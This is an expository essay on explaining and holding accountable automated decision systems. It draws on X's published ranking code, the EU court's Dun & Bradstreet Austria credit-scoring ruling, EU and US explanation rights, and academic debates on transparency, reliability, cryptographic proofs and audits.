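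The change matters for anyone looking for political bias. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher in Hamburg, writes in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* that the earlier code revealed preferences for Musk's posts. Twitter's engineers said at the time that the labels in question were only for measurement. Either way, an outsider could find the lines and ask about them. The new network learns from users' reactions, so it can come to favour posts that provoke anger without anyone programming it to. Wiedemann believes it does, but no one can confirm this from the released code.

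X has published more since January. In May it added a small two-layer trained model so that outsiders could run the ranking code from start to finish. In July, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised to open the whole codebase after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that it matched the running system. That check matters because outsiders can't use the published code to explain the feed if the feed runs on different code.

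On 13 August X released the working weights and the code that limits the visibility of posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that, under those weights, copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it. X also began testing a tool that shows some users the labels on their accounts and posts. According to Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026), the company wanted to let people answer for themselves "why they see particular content". A vice president at X suggested that users give the code and their account data to a language model and ask it what affects their posts. The tests of self-written explanations suggest that such a model may well produce a plausible answer whether or not the answer is right.

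The weights alone do not answer X's question. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the latest code, Mick reports that in early December a like was worth 0.708 points and "not interested" was worth −55.72. Suppose for simplicity that these were the only two actions and that the model made the following predictions about two posts.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of "not interested" | Score |
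|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.071 − 0.056 = 0.015 |
| Post B | 5% | 0.01% | 0.035 − 0.006 = 0.030 |

Post B ranks higher, although the user is only half as likely to like it. The weights show that A lost because of its higher chance of "not interested". But A's author will want to know why the model put that chance at 0.1 per cent rather than 0.01, and that depends on the trained network. An anonymous guide to the August release, *What's missing*, lists the network's live weights among what X had still not published.

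The weights also change. Mick traces the weight for "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, in four steps. An explanation of why a post did badly in September could therefore be wrong for the same post in November, so anyone investigating a complaint would need to know which version was running at the time.

X's releases are weaker evidence for the argument than they may appear, because outsiders have never had the whole system. They may have failed to explain the feed because parts of it were secret, and not because it was too hard to understand. With the live model, a researcher could change one feature of a post, rerun the ranking and see what happened. August's release supports a narrower point, because it made the weights public and the part of the question that remained was about a learned model.

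The releases gave users some information they could act on. Someone who finds a label on their post can change how they write or complain in public. But X chose what to publish and when, and the releases do not oblige it to answer questions about a particular post. In Bovens's terms, X has provided information without answering to a forum.

### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom court documents call CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

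The company had told CK her score and explained that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", but she still didn't know which facts had counted against her. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that these disclosures were not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

The decision became final, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce it, saying the company had already done its duty. CK sued again. Vienna's Administrative Court then noticed that the score the company had disclosed showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the original refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The company had apparently explained the wrong result, a more serious problem than an explanation that was hard to understand.

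The court appointed an expert to say what CK would need. The expert's list included:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let CK check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers. But the list would contain other people's data and probably trade secrets. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how far CK's rights went.

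In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Lawyers had disputed whether this right existed, partly because the word "explanation" appears in the regulation's introductory recitals but not in its articles on automated decisions. The court derived the right from the purpose of the rules, reasoning that people can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

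The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. According to the judges, neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. A company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated to explain.

This comes close to the third step of the argument, that access to a model's internals does not by itself provide understanding. The ruling shows that a court with the power to bind others treats intelligibility as part of transparency and regards a bare disclosure as a failure to give an account. The judges did not test whether anyone could follow the formula, so the ruling is not experimental evidence about human understanding.

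The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a company's statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as the lender's "two missed payments instead of three". If CK learned that she would have got the contract with a different address, she could hardly be expected to move, but she would have a strong reason to object.

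But a single counterfactual might not satisfy the suggestion, because the judges referred to variation in the personal data "taken into account", which seems to cover all the data the company used. In the example with law students' grades, the counterfactuals for white students left out race, although the network relied on it. A company would find it harder to leave out a factor if it had to report the effect of varying each one.

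The word "actually" in the ruling also requires the explanation to be faithful as well as clear. If the company did produce two different results for CK, it would have to explain how it reached the one that counted against her and why the other differed.

To check whether an explanation is faithful, a customer needs to see more than the explanation itself, but the company may claim that the rest is a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a business secret. The judges ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see.

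CK is therefore entitled to an explanation she can understand, while an authority with its own experts may receive the formula and use it to check that the explanation is true. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary published a few days later, notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weighs their data. They depend on the authority to decide whether they may learn this.

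The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court, so after its ruling, judges in Vienna still had to decide what the company must hand over. More than five years had passed since CK won in October 2019. The interpretation also binds other national courts when a similar question comes before them.

### Legal rights to an explanation in December 2026

The GDPR remains the main source of these rights in Europe. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on their explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, they can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds the right to meaningful information about the logic involved, which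 the Court of Justice has interpreted as a right to an explanation.

The word "solely" limits these rights. In CK's case, one company calculated the score and another refused the contract, so each might have denied making an automated decision. The Court had closed most of this gap in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it.

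Smart Check would have been a harder case. Amsterdam states in its register entry that no decision-making was automated, because one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided on the benefit. A wrongly flagged applicant might therefore have had no right under Article 15 to learn why the model flagged them, even though the investigation could distress them and delay their benefit.

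Newer rules cover more of the decisions that people make with a program's help. Under Article 18 of the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, a borrower can ask for a clear explanation and a human review whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if the assessment is only partly automated. National laws implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

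Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, a category that includes many systems for judging creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. A person significantly harmed by the decision can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if an employee made the final decision, so it could help someone in the position of Amsterdam's applicants. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

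Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for credit and benefits. The proposal did not name Article 86, but it would delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and without these it is hard to say whom the article protects. The GDPR is therefore the safer basis for a claim in late 2026.

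The United States has no general equivalent, but for decades its lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a program makes the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

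In one respect, this requires less than the European ruling suggests. Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short or how much longer it should have been. An applicant learns where to look for a mistake in their file, but not what would have changed the decision.

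The commentary also lets lenders choose whom to compare an applicant with. They may, for example, find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different answers, much as Shapley values change with the background data.

The refused applicant in the earlier example had an income of €50,000, which contributed 2.0 to the score, and three missed payments, which contributed −1.5. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed, who had the same average income and an average of two missed payments. The applicant falls short only on missed payments, by 0.5, so the letter would cite missed payments. If the lender instead uses the average for all applicants, which is an income of €80,000, worth 3.2, and two missed payments, the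 shortfall on income is 1.2 and the letter would put income first. Both letters would be accurate and would follow an approved method, but an applicant who received the second might never think to check whether the record of missed payments was correct.

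## What else does accountability need, and can it do without explanations?

Both of the lender's letters would give the applicant a true reason for the refusal. But they would not show whether the reason is a good one, and they would change nothing unless somebody could act on them. Some critics therefore think accountability needs much more than explanations. Others think it can do without them, as long as the classifier is reliable or outsiders can check it in other ways.

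### Knowing a rule and knowing why it is justified

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two problems that people tend to conflate when they call for explanations. A model is inscrutable if people can inspect it and still not understand its rules. It is nonintuitive if people understand the rules but can't tell by intuition whether they make sense. A clear description of the rules makes a model less inscrutable, but it doesn't help people judge whether a nonintuitive rule makes sense.

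In Miller's example, "because it has eight legs" explains why the program chose the label "spider", but does not show that labelling by legs is right. Scorpions, ticks and harvestmen also have eight legs, so the rule works only if none of them appear in the images. Anyone who knows this can spot the fault on hearing the rule. Selbst and Barocas argue that people who want explanations usually rely on this kind of intuition to judge a rule from its description, often without noticing.

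People can judge obviously good and obviously bad rules by intuition, but organisations often use machine learning because it finds patterns that nobody would have thought of. Suppose a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants who type their names in capital letters, and these applicants do default more often. The rule is easy to understand, yet most people would not know whether it is a fair reason to refuse a loan. Typing in capitals might reflect carelessness with forms, or be a proxy for age or poor eyesight.

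For such cases, Selbst and Barocas want organisations to document how they developed the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. The lender's records might show whether anyone checked what typing in capitals stands for, and how much accuracy the model would lose without it. Clancey came to see the justification of MYCIN's rules in a similar way. Such records can show that an organisation took care, but it may still have adopted an unfair rule.

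### An audience that can act

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limits of transparency as an ideal in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), and several of them apply to explanations too. Disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and it may make people more cynical. It also leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out why it matters. An organisation can use disclosure to hide things, for example by burying an incriminating record in hundreds of reams of paper. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across the whole system, including its people and institutions, instead of only inside the program.

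Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, argue that transparency depends on a critical audience, people who are both able and willing to examine a model. They draw on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and industry. One was the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions that anyone could inspect. Its developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation, and felt that people challenged the results less because the model was open. This is only the developers' impression, but it suggests that openness can reassure people who never check the model.

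Expert reviewers have blind spots. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British pensions model that simulates individual people over time. The office was well qualified because it used the same kind of model, but this also made it unlikely to question whether that kind was the right one to use. Even one of Pensim2's developers, who worked with the model daily, said they had "no idea" how its parameters had been derived.

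The US Census Bureau had plenty of critical experts. It protects people's answers with differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures. Because the method stays secure when outsiders know how it works, the bureau could publish the details for the first time, and it invited experts and the public to take part. According to Abdu, Chambers and colleagues (2024), this did not produce the accountability and trust the bureau had hoped for. Lower trust need not be a failure, since a critical audience may have good reasons for distrust, but the lack of accountability is harder to excuse.

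Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, add that people need to be able to act on the information. They discuss Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, which gave workers no way to warn each other about bad clients. Turkopticon, a separate website, let workers share information about clients and use it together to press for better jobs, even though they learned nothing about Amazon's code.

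### Who writes the explanation

The organisation that made a decision usually also writes the explanation. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) argues that this makes explanations a poor substitute for disclosure. Outsiders can read a disclosed document for themselves, but if the organisation keeps the document secret and only explains it, they have to rely on its account, often with no independent check. Raw records are harder to read but leave less room for manipulation. An organisation can also keep its records secret by claiming that its explanation makes disclosure unnecessary.

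Busuioc and colleagues agree that disclosure alone does not produce accountability, but they call it an indispensable first step and blame weak institutions when nothing follows from it. They also argue that although most people can't read a file of weights, journalists, academics, lawyers and campaign groups can read it on their behalf and raise the alarm.

One example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities used a learning algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. When victims tried to challenge the system, they were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. Officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so". The case shows that officials cannot explain a decision without access to the information behind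 it. It doesn't show whether disclosure or a real explanation would have helped the families more, because they had neither.

The lender and the refused applicant also want different things from an explanation. The applicant needs the reason most likely to win an appeal, but if that reason is unlawful, a letter that states it is evidence against the lender. A provider can produce an explanation that makes a biased model look fair, so a regulator has to be able to check explanations against the model itself. The EU court's ruling on credit scores partly meets this need, because it lets an authority see what the company withholds from the customer.

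Babic and Cohen (2023) go further in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, calling explainable AI "fool's gold" that is of very little value to lawmakers who want transparency. Like Rudin, they prefer interpretable models, but they expect these models to be less accurate in some cases, including in medicine, and want policymakers to face that trade-off openly.

Even an honest explanation can give an organisation more power over the people it judges. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that uses counterfactual explanations to tell parents what they must change to get their child back. The parents might have to move house or start mental health treatment, with little choice but to comply and no way to find out why the change matters. The explanation would also make them responsible for meeting the program's standard, even though they may want to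 dispute the standard itself.

Pamuk doubts that full disclosure would help, because only AI experts, many of them from private companies, could interpret the material. The public would then depend on unelected people whom nobody can hold to account. This is a fair criticism of the hope that experts will warn the public about problems, though journalists and campaign groups can at least contradict each other in public.

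Pamuk instead wants governments to justify the whole system by standards that the public has settled politically. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to find foreign students who appeared to support terrorist groups on social media, and would revoke their visas. In the first month and a half, 1,400 revocations were reported. A student might learn from a counterfactual which post to delete. To justify the system, the department would have to defend treating such posts as support for terrorism and say how many mistakes it would accept. But a student whom the tool had confused with someone else would still need an explanation of their own case.

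Demands for public justification can also lead people to hide their real reasons and invent others, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops this criticism for fields that require expertise. An experienced caseworker might overrule a program because of a subtle inconsistency in an application, then write down a cruder reason that outsiders find plausible but that isn't faithful to the actual decision.

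### Is a reliable classifier enough?

Several philosophers deny that anyone needs to explain a classifier if it is accurate enough. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out their arguments and replies to them. Alex London points out that doctors have often relied on treatments without knowing why they work. Suppose an opaque program diagnoses 95 per cent of patients correctly and an explainable one 90 per cent. Among 10,000 patients, the explainable program would misdiagnose 500 more. London thinks doctors who want to prevent harm should choose the more accurate program.

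Durán and Jongsma defend a similar view called computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in trusting a program's results if it is a reliable process, even when they can't follow its workings. Reliability here means more than a high test score. A program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well and still not count as reliable, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. Krishnan adds that investigators don't need explanations to find discrimination either. They can compare outcomes across groups and use existing techniques to correct any bias.

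Buijsman replies that an accurate program does not guarantee accurate decisions when a person has the final say. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent of the time with help from a program that was 86 per cent accurate. When they disagreed with the program, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters with a program that was 85 per cent accurate put in less effort and did worse than those with one that was 75 per cent accurate.

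These results show that reliability is not enough, but they do not show that explanations would help. In the skin-cancer experiment, written explanations made laypeople more likely to accept wrong labels. Buijsman concedes that current explanations usually fall short of what the argument requires. Someone who cares only about outcomes could also conclude from the hotel reviews that the program should decide alone, since it would be right 86 per cent of the time.

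A different reply concerns procedural justice, the idea that people are entitled to a fair process as well as a good result. Buijsman compares the reliability view to John Rawls's account of criminal trials, in which a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Critics of opaque AI answer that the person facing the decision is owed more than reliability. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, Vaassen appeals to their autonomy, and Lazar appeals to the need for power over them to be legitimate.

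Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and 95 per cent of those refusals are correct. The other 500 people should have got a loan. The 95 per cent figure applies equally to all 10,000, so none of the 500 can use it to show that the lender made a mistake in their case. To do that, they need to know something about how the lender reached its decision, or get somebody to decide again.

The reliability view is much stronger for medicine than for lending. A patient and a doctor both want the right diagnosis, and later tests often show whether they got it. A lender's interests can conflict with an applicant's. The lender also never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the evidence that its classifier is reliable is weakest for those applicants, who are also the most likely to complain.

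Buijsman proposes explaining the decision rather than the program. An opaque program can support a person's work as long as that person can justify the final decision without referring to the program. For example, it might point out unusual entries in a loan application for an employee to examine. The employee's justification would probably satisfy an applicant who wants to know why the employee refused the loan. This kind of justification would help less if Smart Check had wrongly flagged someone in Amsterdam. An investigator could explain every finding without mentioning the program, but the applicant still wouldn't know why the city had investigated them and not their neighbour.

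### Does explanation make machine learning redundant?

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also argues that the duty to explain depends on the decision. People don't have to explain everything they decide, and a program's harmless decisions don't need explaining either. But a person who is refused a loan deserves an explanation, and Robbins concludes that lenders should not use opaque machine learning to refuse loans.

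The "catch" in the title is an argument that an explainable learning system would be pointless:

1. An explanation lets people control a decision only if they can tell whether the considerations behind it are acceptable.
2. To tell this, they must already know which considerations are acceptable for that decision.
3. If they know this, programmers can write those considerations into an ordinary program.
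4. So nobody needs machine learning for decisions that require explanations.

Step 3 is the weakest, because a lender may know that income and missed payments are acceptable considerations without knowing how much each should count. In the earlier example, the weights of 0.4 and −0.5 came from training, and a programmer with a list of acceptable considerations would have had to guess them. Robbins is mainly concerned with deep networks, so a lender that accepts the conclusion could perhaps still train a simple model on approved features.

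Step 2 is also doubtful, because people can recognise a bad reason without a complete list of good ones. Nobody at Amazon needed such a list to see that a recruitment tool shouldn't penalise the word "women" on a CV. But Robbins is right about the rule on capital letters. If nobody knows whether a consideration is acceptable, people can't tell whether a refusal based on it was fair, even with an explanation.

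### Are people held to a lower standard?

People often can't explain their own decisions accurately. John Zerilli and colleagues have argued that critics hold programs to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge gives reasons for a sentence without having to describe what happened in their brain. On this view, an explanation of a program's decision should give the kind of everyday reasons that people give each other, and doesn't need to describe the program's internal workings.

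This objection counts against demanding to see every weight, but it has less force against human-understandable explanations, which can give everyday reasons such as "eight legs" or "three missed payments". In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli says that explanations matter when people need to know how a decision about them was made so that they can challenge or appeal it.

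There are also reasons to ask more of a program than of a person in some respects. A biased model can affect every applicant a lender has, while a biased loan officer affects only those in one office. A court can't question the model under oath as it could the officer, only the people who built it. But the lender can rerun the model with one fact changed, while an officer can only guess what they would have done.

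Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, report the views of a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, who recommend holding AI to a similar standard as people for the present. They expect a legally useful explanation to answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
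- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

They don't want explanations for everything, because explanations take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. In their account, society expects an explanation when a decision affects somebody else, when knowing about a mistake would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one.

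The last condition is hard to apply to classifiers. A bizarre result gives a person grounds for suspicion, but a wrongful refusal usually looks like a correct one. Robbins asks how anyone would know that a wrongly refused applicant had been harmed and could demand an explanation. For such decisions, an automatic duty to give reasons, like the one American lenders have, seems better than waiting for someone to become suspicious.

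### Proving that an organisation followed its rule

Even if an organisation publishes its rule, people may wonder whether it used that rule on them. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) propose a way to prove that it did, without publishing the rule. They call the goal procedural regularity, which means that an organisation announces its rules in advance and applies them consistently.

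One of their tools is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before it takes any applications, the lender combines its weights w with a random number r and computes a short code:

C = H(w, r)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a code of fixed length. Nobody can work back from the code to the weights, or feasibly find different weights that give the same code. The random number r stops outsiders from guessing likely weights and checking each guess against C. The lender publishes C and keeps w and r secret. It can't secretly change the weights later, because the new weights wouldn't match C.

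A second tool, the zero-knowledge proof, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an applicant with data x and result y, the lender proves this statement:

"I know a w and an r such that H(w, r) = C, and the model with weights w gives y for x."

In the earlier example, w contains 0.4, −0.5 and −1, x is an income of €50,000 with three missed payments, and y is a refusal. The applicant learns that the committed model refuses this application, but not what the weights are. In some versions of the method, the checker sends random challenges, and a lying lender has at most an even chance of passing each one, so its chance of passing 40 in a row is less than one in a trillion.

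Kroll and colleagues also apply their tools to the American diversity visa lottery, where the outcome is supposed to depend on luck. An official who controls the random numbers could keep drawing until a friend wins. One general remedy is for the agency to commit to a secret number first and then combine it with another drawn in public. As long as the agency can't predict the public number, it can't control the result.

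A proof tied to the actual decision would have exposed the mismatch between CK's two credit results, and X could use one to show that its published ranking code is the code that runs. But an organisation must design its system for this from the start, and for a large network the proofs take far more computing than the decisions.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can be applied consistently and still be a bad rule. They show how to extend the method to prove some facts about the rule itself, such as that a lender's model ignores race. But Amazon's tool could have passed a similar test for gender, because gender was not among its inputs. Procedural regularity gives applicants a valuable assurance that the same rule was applied to everyone, but a court may still need to understand the rule to decide whether it is lawful.

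### Audits, appeals and liability

An outside audit can find unfair patterns without explaining any single decision. Krishnan would detect discrimination this way, and figures on outcomes were enough to end Amsterdam's Smart Check. Kroll and colleagues note that individuals can't discover discrimination by examining only their own cases, because it shows up only in a comparison with others.

An audit has the opposite weakness. It might show that a lender wrongly refuses one group twice as often as another, without identifying which members of that group deserved a loan. It may not reveal the cause either, which would make any repair partly guesswork. Auditors also need data that the organisation usually controls, and enough independence to ask it unwelcome questions. The reviewers of Pensim2, for example, had the expertise but shared the developers' basic approach.

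Appeals deal with individual cases, and some depend on explanations more than others. In common-law countries, higher courts can review a decision for certain errors of fact or law. A court has to know the reasoning behind a decision to find an error in it. But an official can also set the first decision aside and judge the case afresh. If a model rejects a loan application and a loan officer then rereads the whole application and approves it, the applicant gets the loan without anyone explaining the model.

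A fresh decision is the best case for accountability without explanation, but it has drawbacks. An applicant who doesn't know the reason for the refusal can't tell which evidence to send, such as proof that a missed payment was the bank's mistake. The officer may defer to the model's original answer. And if nobody finds out what went wrong, the model will make the same mistake with the next applicant. Buijsman similarly argues that accountability normally improves a process over time because explanations show people what to change.

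Courts can also impose consequences without knowing the reasons for a decision. Doshi-Velez and Kortz describe strict liability, under which a manufacturer must compensate someone injured by a badly designed product, no matter how it chose the design. This gives companies an incentive to test their products, and the injured person doesn't have to understand them. A similar rule could work for a classifier that causes visible injuries, such as one that steers a car. It would work less well for refused loans, because a court would first have to establish that the refusal was wrong, and the reason for the refusal is often the best evidence.

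### Which questions can each person get answered?

Applicants, employees, auditors and courts need different information, so it makes little sense to call a system transparent without saying to whom. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) propose a formal definition of transparency relative to a role, such as job candidate or auditor. Each role has legitimate questions that go with its rights and duties, and a system is transparent to that role to the degree that it can answer them.

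To test this, they draw the decision process as a network. Its points are places that hold information, such as an application form or a score, and its links are the steps that turn one piece of information into another. Each role has access to only part of the network. Roughly, the information a role can access settles a question if it rules out every answer but one.

Suppose the lender bought its model from a vendor that keeps the weights secret. The refused applicant asks an employee whether two missed payments instead of three would have been enough. The employee can see the applicant's data, the estimated 38 per cent chance of repayment and the lender's threshold of 50 per cent, but can't tell whether one fewer missed payment would raise the estimate to, say, 45 per cent or 55. The vendor can calculate that the new estimate would be exactly 50 per cent, but it doesn't know the lender's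 threshold. The lender and vendor can tell the applicant that the answer is yes only by combining what they know.

An assessor who examines only the model can easily miss this kind of gap. The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of a system and the organisation that deploys it, but Brännström and colleagues argue that existing assessment tools usually cover only one of the two. They applied their method to an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, using interviews and workshops to map the whole hiring process. A rejected candidate who asks "why was I rejected?" is asking about that whole process, including the other candidates and the people who made the choice.

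The method deliberately does not consider whether anyone can understand the answer. Brännström and colleagues argue that a system must contain a true answer before anyone can explain it well, and that questions tied to a person's own rights will tend to have answers they can follow. But by their definition, an applicant given every weight and the threshold would have an answer to the question about missed payments, even if they could not work it out. The weights of a large neural network may determine the answer to a question even when no known method is sure to find it in a reasonable time.

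Mapping the process is more useful as a check on what an organisation will be able to explain later. A municipality that does this before it buys a recruitment tool can still require the vendor, in the contract, to rerun the model when a rejected candidate asks what would have changed the result.
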